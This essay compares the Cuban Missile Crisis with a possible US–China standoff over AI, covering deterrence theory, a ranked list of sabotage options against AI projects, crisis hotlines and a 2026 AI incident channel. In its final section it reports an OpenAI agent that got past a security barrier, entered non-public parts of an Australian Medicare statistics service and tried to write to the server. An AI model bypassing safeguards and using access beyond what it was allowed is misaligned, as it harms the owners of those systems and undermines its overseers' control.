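# The Cuban Missile Crisis as a Guide to a Future US–China Standoff over AI

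## How the 1962 crisis unfolded and ended

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a thirteen-day confrontation in October 1962 between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles that Soviet forces were secretly installing in Cuba. People who write about artificial intelligence return to it because they foresee a similar standoff, in which the United States or China fears that the other is about to gain a decisive lead through AI. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of recent scholarship, Americans had feared since the Soviet Sputnik satellites of 1957 that their country was falling behind in technology, and that fear helped make the 1962 crisis dangerous.

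### Discovery, secret debate and the quarantine

On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, over Cuba and photographed launch pads for medium-range ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders had repeatedly denied placing such weapons there. President John F. Kennedy learned of the photographs on the morning of 16 October and met his advisers, a group later known as the ExComm, before lunch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *JFK Learns That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba* (2026), the missiles would put at least a third of the continental United States at risk. Kennedy decided immediately that they had to go, but had not decided how to remove them.

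At their first meeting, the president's advisers leaned towards an air strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, raised the possibility of a blockade. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, disliked the idea of a surprise attack and passed a note comparing himself to Tojo, the Japanese leader, planning Pearl Harbor. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted any action to leave everybody "a chance to pull away". The generals disagreed. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force, told the president that a blockade would lead straight to war and was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. According to TIME, he also assured the president that the Soviets would not respond to an attack on Cuba.

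The argument stayed secret for almost a week, which gave Kennedy time to move away from the air strike. On the evening of 22 October he told the country about the missiles in a broadcast address, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop weapons from reaching Cuba. Hours earlier Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees, had told him that a blockade was too little. Russell wanted air strikes or an invasion at once, and Kennedy answered that immediate military action was impractical and reckless, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President John F. Kennedy Tells the World* (2026).

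The blockade was useful for signalling, since it could do nothing about the missiles already on the island. Signalling means using words or acts to show a rival what one will do, and it is credible when faking it would take substantial resources or risk. Placing warships across a shipping lane met that test, as did the nuclear alert that went with it. When the blockade took effect, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, went to Defcon 2, the readiness level just below nuclear war. This was the only time it did so in the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). Soviet ships carrying missile equipment turned back before they reached the blockade line.

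The two governments were also talking privately. Late on 23 October, Robert Kennedy visited Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and said he had come on his own initiative. Dobrynin reported this to his ministry in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962). But in *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), written the next day, Robert Kennedy told the president that he had made his points "as you suggested". This pretence is typical of a back channel, which is private communication between governments that takes place outside formal diplomacy and can be denied.

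### Khrushchev's two messages

By 26 October Kennedy thought that the missiles would leave only if he invaded or traded something for them. That evening he received a long, emotional letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Khrushchev proposed that the United States promise not to invade Cuba, after which Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there. Soviet officials had delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow that morning, and translating and transmitting it took more than eleven hours, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *John Scali Has Lunch With a Soviet Spy* (2026). (The Moscow–Washington hotline followed in 1963.)

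The letter was vague about the missiles themselves, and Kennedy's advisers filled the gap with terms they had heard from a journalist. John Scali of ABC News had lunched that day with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington, and reported that the Soviets would remove the missiles under United Nations inspection if the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. Rusk mistook this for the first concrete Soviet offer. Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found from Feklisov's cables that the Soviet leadership had not started the conversation, and that his report reached the Foreign Ministry only after Khrushchev had sent both of his letters. Each man later insisted that the other had proposed the terms. The contact had no effect on Soviet decisions, yet Kennedy believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. An unofficial channel like this can mislead a government because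 it is hard to check whom the messenger represents.

On the morning of Saturday 27 October, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message, which added the demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev argued that Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, while Cuba was ninety miles by sea from the American coast. The Jupiters were already obsolete and American officials had discussed withdrawing them, but the ExComm feared that giving them up under threat would shake the NATO allies' confidence.

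Khrushchev was ready to withdraw and was bargaining over the terms. According to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he thought an American attack unlikely by then, told his colleagues that they should not be obstinate, and added the demand about foreign bases because getting it would let them "end up victorious". These notes are evidence against the CIA analysts' guess that hardliners in the Soviet leadership had forced his hand.

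### 27 October

The Americans could not know that, and the military position was getting worse. The CIA director reported that morning that five missile sites were operational and a sixth would be ready within a day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed air strikes followed by an invasion.

Their proposal shows why crisis stability was weak in Cuba. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects a fight. Each day of waiting left more missiles able to fire, so anyone who thought war was coming had a reason to bomb soon. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, put pressure on the Soviet side by writing to Khrushchev that an invasion was imminent and that the Soviets should fire their nuclear missiles if it came. Khrushchev said days later, in a conversation published in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban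 Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), that the letter had left him aghast. He and Kennedy both resisted the pressure to strike because they believed a nuclear exchange would ruin everyone.

Then a missile brought down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. On the same day, another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew more than three hundred miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and two American F-102s took off to escort it home. Because of the alert, the F-102s carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles instead of their usual ones. The U-2's pilot got back to Alaska with no fuel left. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (2026), Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

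That night, American ships and aircraft had forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface with exhausted batteries. It carried one nuclear torpedo. When its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the tower, planes were passing twenty or thirty metres overhead, shining searchlights in his eyes and firing cannon around the boat. He apparently concluded that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking his way down the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down before the order reached the torpedo crew. This account comes from the National Security Archive (2022), which notes that the officers who described the torpedo order had not been on the tower. Arkhipov had been there, but when he spoke publicly in 1997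 he avoided the subject of the nuclear weapon and left out his own part. The fright on the tower is well attested. Savitsky probably gave the order, but the evidence for it is second-hand.

Kennedy's advisers did not know this, nor did they know of a larger danger on the island. Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads for battlefield use: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft, according to Soviet military records published by the National Security Archive (2013). Declassified American documents show that American intelligence detected none of these warheads during the crisis. Analysts saw a Luna launcher in photographs but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. The Pentagon estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties in ten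 days, assuming that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

Historians still disagree about whether local commanders could have fired these weapons on their own authority. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that they had oral permission to do so against an American landing. The written order exists only as an unsigned draft. On 27 October the Soviet defence minister cabled a strict ban on any use without instructions from Moscow, which suggests that someone there was worried about unauthorised use. The commanders were physically able to fire the weapons without Moscow's help, whereas the longer-range missiles apparently needed codes from Moscow.

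Both leaders had been practising brinkmanship, which means raising the shared risk of war so that the other side backs down first. The strategy works only to the extent that leaders can also stop raising the risk, and on 27 October a lost pilot and a blinded captain were raising it outside their control. The best-known estimate puts the chance of war between one in three and even. It is usually attributed to Kennedy, on the word of his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, though the Harvard Gazette (2007) credits the same range to historians judging in hindsight. Either way, it is an impression, and nobody has shown how to calculate such a number.

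### The meeting at the Justice Department

That evening Kennedy settled on two replies, one public and one private. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) responded to the friendlier of Khrushchev's messages. It required that work on the bases stop and that the weapons be made inoperable under United Nations arrangements, and it did not mention Turkey. Kennedy's brother was to deliver the private reply orally. Rusk suggested it to a small group in the president's office, who agreed to tell no one else.

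Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 and met him half an hour later. Dobrynin sent his account of the meeting to Moscow that night, as *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy's account, *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), is dated 30 October.

Robert Kennedy began by warning Dobrynin that an American pilot was dead, that the reconnaissance flights had to continue, and that the Americans would fire back if anyone fired on them again. According to his memorandum, he said bluntly that the Soviets must commit by the next day to removing the bases, or "we would remove them". In Dobrynin's account, Kennedy sounded more anxious. He said that bombing the bases would bring Soviet retaliation somewhere in Europe and then a war that killed millions, and mentioned in passing that some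 of the generals were itching for a fight.

The public offer came next. The United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviets stopped work and disabled the missiles under international control. In the memorandum, the pledge against invasion also depended on Cuba ending its subversion elsewhere in Latin America, but Dobrynin did not report this condition.

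Dobrynin then asked about Turkey, and the two accounts differ on the answer. Dobrynin reported Robert Kennedy as saying that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if Turkey was the only obstacle, but needed four or five months to withdraw the missiles under NATO's procedures. Robert Kennedy wrote that there could be "no quid pro quo". In his typescript he added that he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily if four or five months passed, but someone crossed that sentence out by hand.

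The last element was secrecy. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that an announcement would tear NATO apart, that the president could say nothing in public about Turkey, and that only two or three other people in Washington knew. He asked for an answer the next day. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy called this a request and not an ultimatum, but in Kennedy's own account he called it "a statement of fact."

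Dobrynin's account of the Jupiters deserves more trust. He had little reason to invent a concession that his own government would try to hold the Americans to. He also reported, in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), that Robert Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" on the Turkish bases on 30 October, the same date as the memorandum that denies a deal. Former American officials long preferred to call it an assurance about something the president meant to do anyway. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Bernstein calls it a "hedged promise", which is fair. The Americans kept the promise, and the Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963.

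### What moved Khrushchev

On the morning of 28 October, Washington time, Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles. His announcement came within hours of the meeting, which suggests that the secret assurance about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey persuaded him. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue for something close to this in a commentary that the National Security Archive reprints. They say Robert Kennedy weakened his own threat by admitting that he expected Soviet retaliation, which he would have played down if he had been relying on the threat alone. They conclude that he was asking for help in avoiding a war, and that the mixture of pressure and concession succeeded where pressure alone might have failed.

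The Soviet notes cast doubt on this account. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), the minutes for 28 October, records near the top that Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles and was already dictating his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report on the meeting appears only in the continuation of the session. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he heard what Robert Kennedy had offered. The notes are terse and their numbered items run out of sequence, so they are strong evidence but not proof.

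Two days later, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that he had to act fast because an American invasion seemed close. Fear of war was therefore probably the main reason he retreated. The trade may have hurried him and made the retreat easier to bear, and he cared enough about it to ask Kennedy for written confirmation. The evidence doesn't show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused, and Bernstein found no answer in the American documents either.

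The settlement took weeks to carry out. Castro, whom nobody had consulted, refused to admit United Nations inspectors, so the Americans checked the withdrawal from the air and from ships. Kennedy ended the quarantine on 20 November. When the tactical warheads left on 1 December, the Americans still did not know they had been in Cuba.

### How the trade stayed secret

An unsigned letter from Khrushchev arrived on 29 October, asking for confirmation of the promise. Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. He told Dobrynin that the oral promise would stand, but that such a letter could do irreparable harm to his political career if it became public.

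Kennedy protected the secret more actively. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes how he telephoned his three living predecessors and misled them, telling Harry Truman that he had rejected a trade for the missiles in Turkey. He also helped two friendly journalists with an article in *The Saturday Evening Post* that December. The article published the line attributed to Rusk, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked", and quoted an unnamed official who said that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" because he favoured trading bases. Kennedy had pencilled in the Munich remark himself. Stevenson was blamed for openly proposing to colleagues, early in the crisis, roughly the trade that Kennedy secretly made.

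The secrecy around the trade misled government officials as well as the public. About two weeks after the crisis, a Pentagon office that did not know about the trade wrote a study of the crisis's lessons. It concluded that the Soviets withdrew because they "saw they were going to face conflict in Cuba and lose". The National Security Archive (2023) found that even the Air Force officers who took down the Jupiter missiles did not know that removing them was part of the trade.

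In Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, he refuses any bargain over the American missiles in Turkey. He had written explicitly in his diary that they were part of the deal, but Sorensen, who edited the book, cut the passage. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, disclosed the private assurance in print in 1988. Sorensen admitted the cut only in 1989, when Dobrynin pressed him at a conference in Moscow. By then, a generation of officers, officials and students had learned a version of the crisis in which President Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev backed down without any American offer to remove missiles.

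## The case for using threats to stop a rival's AI project

The Cuban crisis gives some support to people who want governments to threaten a rival's AI project, because Khrushchev probably backed down mainly out of fear of an invasion. The public version of events left out the secret trade, which made the case for standing firm look stronger than it is. The arguments discussed below mostly rest on nuclear deterrence in general, so the parallels with Cuba are this report's interpretation.

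### A standoff over a training run

A standoff is a confrontation in which each government demands that the other give way and both prepare to use force. A standoff over AI might begin when one government's spies learn that a laboratory in the other country is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Progress could then speed up sharply, and a lead of a few months might grow until the rival had superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The government that was behind would fear permanent defeat, especially if it thought the new system could disable its nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

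| October 1962 | A standoff over AI |
|---|---|
| U-2 photographs of launch pads | Intelligence on a training run |
| Missiles becoming operational | An AI system nearing completion |
| The quarantine | Chip cut-offs or cyber sabotage |
| The proposed air strike | An attack on data centres |

In both cases the decision has a deadline. Attacking the Soviet missiles became more dangerous once their crews could fire them, and a government that wants to wreck a training run has to do so before the finished system can help defend itself. Like the quarantine, cutting off chips stops new supplies but does nothing about those that have already arrived. Cyber sabotage can reach equipment already in place, which makes it more like a small, deniable air strike.

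The roles fit less well. Kennedy discovered the threat and had to choose a response, but while the United States leads in AI, China is more likely to be the side that discovers an alarming project and has to decide whether to act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, though it calls the lead fragile. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones.

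### Why a government might choose pressure

If China waited too long to act and superintelligence let the United States disarm it, Beijing could not correct its mistake afterwards. Nor could it rely much on American promises of restraint. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that almost nothing Washington said beforehand would bind it later, because the usual means of international pressure would have stopped working. As a possible exception, he suggests that the United States could build into its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and make the AI block any successor that lacked the rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself so tightly.

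China would have reason to object even if it trusted American intentions, because a superintelligence that escaped American control could overpower both countries. Slowing the project would also give researchers more time to learn how to control such a system.

Data centres are also exposed targets, because they are large and immobile and need a great deal of electricity. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes them as increasingly attractive targets for espionage, cyberattack, sabotage and military attack. It adds that the industry is not officially designated as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to it. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

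Finally, a threat that works costs far less than an attack. Kennedy prepared an air strike and an invasion and carried out neither.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on these points in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make this deterrence more stable.

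A state has several ways to sabotage a project, and some are much more violent than others. Delaney ranks them by severity, taking some from *Superintelligence Strategy* and adding his own:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables;
- repeated assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
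- tactical nuclear strikes on the same kind of target;
- nuclear explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across the continent.

He thinks China would be far less willing to use the methods at the bottom of the list than those at the top.

Such threats would stabilise the rivalry, the argument goes, because a government that expects sabotage gains little from a sprint to superintelligence and does better to move slowly, at a pace its rivals can tolerate. Those rivals need not sprint either, because they can stop anyone who tries. Governments would also have a reason to develop verification, or ways to check that the other side has kept its promises, since without it each would suspect the other of a secret project.

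Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the prediction. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage the American project and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. This figure is rough because he treats the steps as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back.

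The 70 per cent looks high for the present. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many parts of the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Delaney himself observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He also thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would still protect China. But in January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, gave a full page to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, known in English as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). Some Chinese officers are evidently thinking about the subject, but one article is weak evidence of what the leadership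 believes.

China might also hold back because it expected to catch up, perhaps by stealing the trained models, or because it never found the right moment to attack. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious red line, but Delaney calls it fuzzy, and the United States could add computing power in steps too small to justify an attack. He answers that an unclear line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it would probably intrude more if it knew that NATO would never shoot. China could also show where its line was by starting with minor sabotage and escalating. This is plausible for a contest that lasts years, but if AI progress became very fast, the two governments might have only months to learn each other's limits.

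Better security could also make deterrence dangerously unstable, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone. Following this reasoning, Delaney suggests that governments that prefer MAIM to a race could build data centres far from cities and military sites, and could forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into their projects and disrupt them without bombs. A government that also has to keep its models away from criminals and terrorists seems unlikely to agree to that.

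### If China were ahead

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what the United States might do if China got ahead. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. He examines the choices the two governments would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it and when both do. AGI is less advanced than superintelligence, so his scenarios could come sooner than the one MAIM is meant to prevent.

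Press headlines focused on bombing, but Stokes recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, closer tracking of the resources going into AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that the state that is behind could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes warns that military strikes on data centres would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (quoted in French translation in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*).

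Stokes also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He allows that AGI may arrive gradually, without a visible moment of arrival. Both points make an early strike harder to justify, since the attacker would be risking war over an advantage that might never appear. Stokes expects constant tension between rivalry and the need to coordinate, and wants policymakers to manage it.

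### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how a government could move from waiting to attacking. The numbers are invented. Acting looks better than waiting when

s × p × L > q × W

Here p is the chance that the rival wins decisively if nobody interferes, L is how bad that loss would be, and s is the share of the danger that sabotage removes. The chance that sabotage leads to war is q, and W is how bad that war would be.

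Suppose s is 0.5, L is 100, q is 0.1 and W is 200. The expected loss from acting is then 0.1 × 200, or 20. If the government puts the chance of a decisive rival victory at 0.2, sabotage reduces its expected loss from that victory by 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10, so the government waits. If new intelligence raises the chance to 0.6, the reduction is 30, so the government acts. It switches from waiting to acting when the chance rises above 0.4.

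War is equally likely and equally terrible in both cases. Only the lagging government's estimate of its rival's progress has changed, and a mistaken report could change that estimate as much as a true one. The rival cannot see the estimate, so it doesn't know how close it is to being attacked. Crisis stability is therefore weak, as it was in Cuba. The lagging government becomes more frightened as the project advances and loses its chance to interfere once the project succeeds.

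If the leader knows that a rival may attack, it may slow down, as supporters of MAIM hope. It may also conceal its progress, spread its computers over more sites or hurry to finish. Hurrying is dangerous because it raises the rival's estimate further. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. In this example both add to the risk, because racing raises the rival's estimate and ambiguity makes it unreliable.

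The threshold for attacking depends on the method. Suppose a cyberattack removes only 30 per cent of the danger but carries a 2 per cent chance of war. The government would act once it put the rival's chance of victory above about 13 per cent. This is why low-level sabotage is the most credible part of MAIM, and why governments might resort to it early and often.

Suppose the rival has protected its project so well that only an air strike would work, and that the strike would halve the danger but carry a 30 per cent risk of war. With the original loss of 100, the government would not strike even if it were certain of defeat, because the strike would reduce its expected loss from defeat by 50 but add an expected loss of 60 from war. But if it believed defeat would be permanent and set the loss at 300, the same defences would not deter it, and it would again strike once the probability of defeat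 passed 0.4.

The value of s is probably the hardest to estimate. Sabotage usually only delays a rival, which can replace destroyed chips, give the surviving ones to a single laboratory and keep what its researchers have learned. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success, but it would remove half the danger only if the attacker used the time to catch up or reach an agreement. The formula also compares acting with doing nothing and leaves out talks, which might reduce the danger with less risk of war.

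### "The Manhattan Trap"

The most serious objection to threats is that they may provoke the war they are meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) provide much of the reasoning behind this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme for AGI.

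Like those who want to race, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that China or Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. An attacker could hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and Katzke and Futerman think this may make an attack more likely, since full retaliation seems less likely. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

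They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war, and reject all three. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and America would have no reason to. The United States might keep the project secret, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or China might not use force because it expected to win the race, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Secrecy that stopped China from keeping up by stealing American research would also give it more reason to use force.

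Katzke and Futerman mainly criticise governments that race to build superintelligence, but their argument extends easily to governments that make threats. A country that hears its rival discuss bombing its data centres may decide that only superintelligence will make it safe, and hurry to build it. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much risk a frightened government might accept. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. Threats to its data centres may not stop a government willing to take that risk.

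They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Racing is better only for a government that expects its rival to race, and a threat of attack could easily create that expectation.

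Supporters of MAIM can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the threat of attack gives a government that understands the danger a reason not to race. Sabotage can also protect a country that holds back. In the illustration, a government that shows restraint while its rival races is left with nothing, and fear of that outcome pushes it to race. If it could reliably stop the rival's project, it could safely wait. And if sabotage began with cyberattacks, which governments already carry out against one another, both sides would have time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

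This reply is good as long as the other side understands what is happening. In 1962, American aircraft over the submarine B-59 were trying to signal, but its captain apparently concluded that war had begun. A government whose largest data centre suddenly failed might not know whether this was a warning or the start of a wider attack, particularly if the saboteur denied responsibility. It would also want to know what it would gain by giving way. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI, and that the United States would then find it easier to slow down. If China kept building while it attacked, he expects the Americans to escalate.

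## The case for private channels and traded concessions

In 1962 each leader gained something by giving way. Khrushchev could say that he had saved Cuba from invasion, and he had Kennedy's private promise to remove the US missiles from Turkey. Kennedy could tell Americans that the Soviet missiles were leaving and that he had given up nothing in return. On the second reading, the crisis ended because the two men could talk privately and each could make a concession without a public defeat.

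The Soviet minutes weaken this reading, since Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before he heard about the offer on the Jupiters. But the case for traded concessions does not depend on that offer having changed his mind. Fear of an invasion gave him a reason to leave Cuba, and Kennedy's public letter of 27 October offered him a way to do it without humiliation, because it contained the pledge against invasion that he had asked for the day before. The secret offer also gave Kennedy, who did not know that Khrushchev was about to retreat, something to try before an air strike.

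### The hotline and the envoy

Slow communication made the bargaining harder. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph runner, and Dobrynin later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes leaders on both sides as chastened by the crisis and eager to handle the next one better. The two governments signed a hotline agreement in Geneva in June 1963, and the line opened that August. The "red telephone," as it is popularly known, was an encrypted telegraph link. Leaders used it during the Six Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

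A hotline lets a leader correct a dangerous mistake quickly, and the recipient knows who sent the message. It would have kept the Americans from mistaking Feklisov, a KGB officer, for Khrushchev's spokesman. It is less suited to a secret bargain, because it leaves a written record in both capitals. Robert Kennedy could discuss the missiles in Turkey with Dobrynin in person, watch his reaction, ask for secrecy and later return a Soviet letter that recorded the promise. If the president had sent the same offer by hotline, Khrushchev would have had written proof of it.

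Washington and Beijing have negotiated several agreements on crisis communication, but War on the Rocks reports that Beijing rarely uses the links in a crisis. *Call me maybe*, an analysis of hotlines and catastrophic risk, adds that nobody has tested whether a hotline can help limit or end a nuclear war, and that existing lines might fail under cyberattack. Vulnerability to cyberattack would be a serious weakness if a standoff over AI began with cyber sabotage.

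### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, including an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the two countries on the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next exchange due "by November 2026".

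The Chinese State Council's version is almost the same, but it keeps the word AI and places the next exchange "in November". The AI item is seventh of the eight outcomes in the Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The same announcement includes an agreement that the two armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

These commitments are thin. Neither government promised to slow AI development, and neither set a date for opening the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that this threshold was still undefined and that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either should do after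 an alert.

Accounts also differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, a New York think tank, told Chinese state television in a programme published on 5 October that he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent is probably the more reliable source, because he had negotiated over the channel before the summit.

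It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during the September trade talks as the first meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next one. Two days later, Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may be all that took place.

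An earlier attempt shows how easily such talks lapse. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, in which Washington sent technical experts while Beijing included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel disappeared when the American administration changed.

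### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The channel is meant for cases like one in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was collecting Australian health data when a security barrier stopped it. It found another way in, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). OpenAI said the model had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. OpenAI noticed the intrusion only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

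Australia is an American ally and accepted that the intrusion was unintended, though its prime minister telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to complain. China might be harder to persuade. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told the journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026) in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, each government would need a way to convince the other that the agent had acted by itself. Xiao Qian, a Chinese academic at Tsinghua University, called the prospect "really terrifying", because people who distrust each other would not know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had attacked them deliberately.

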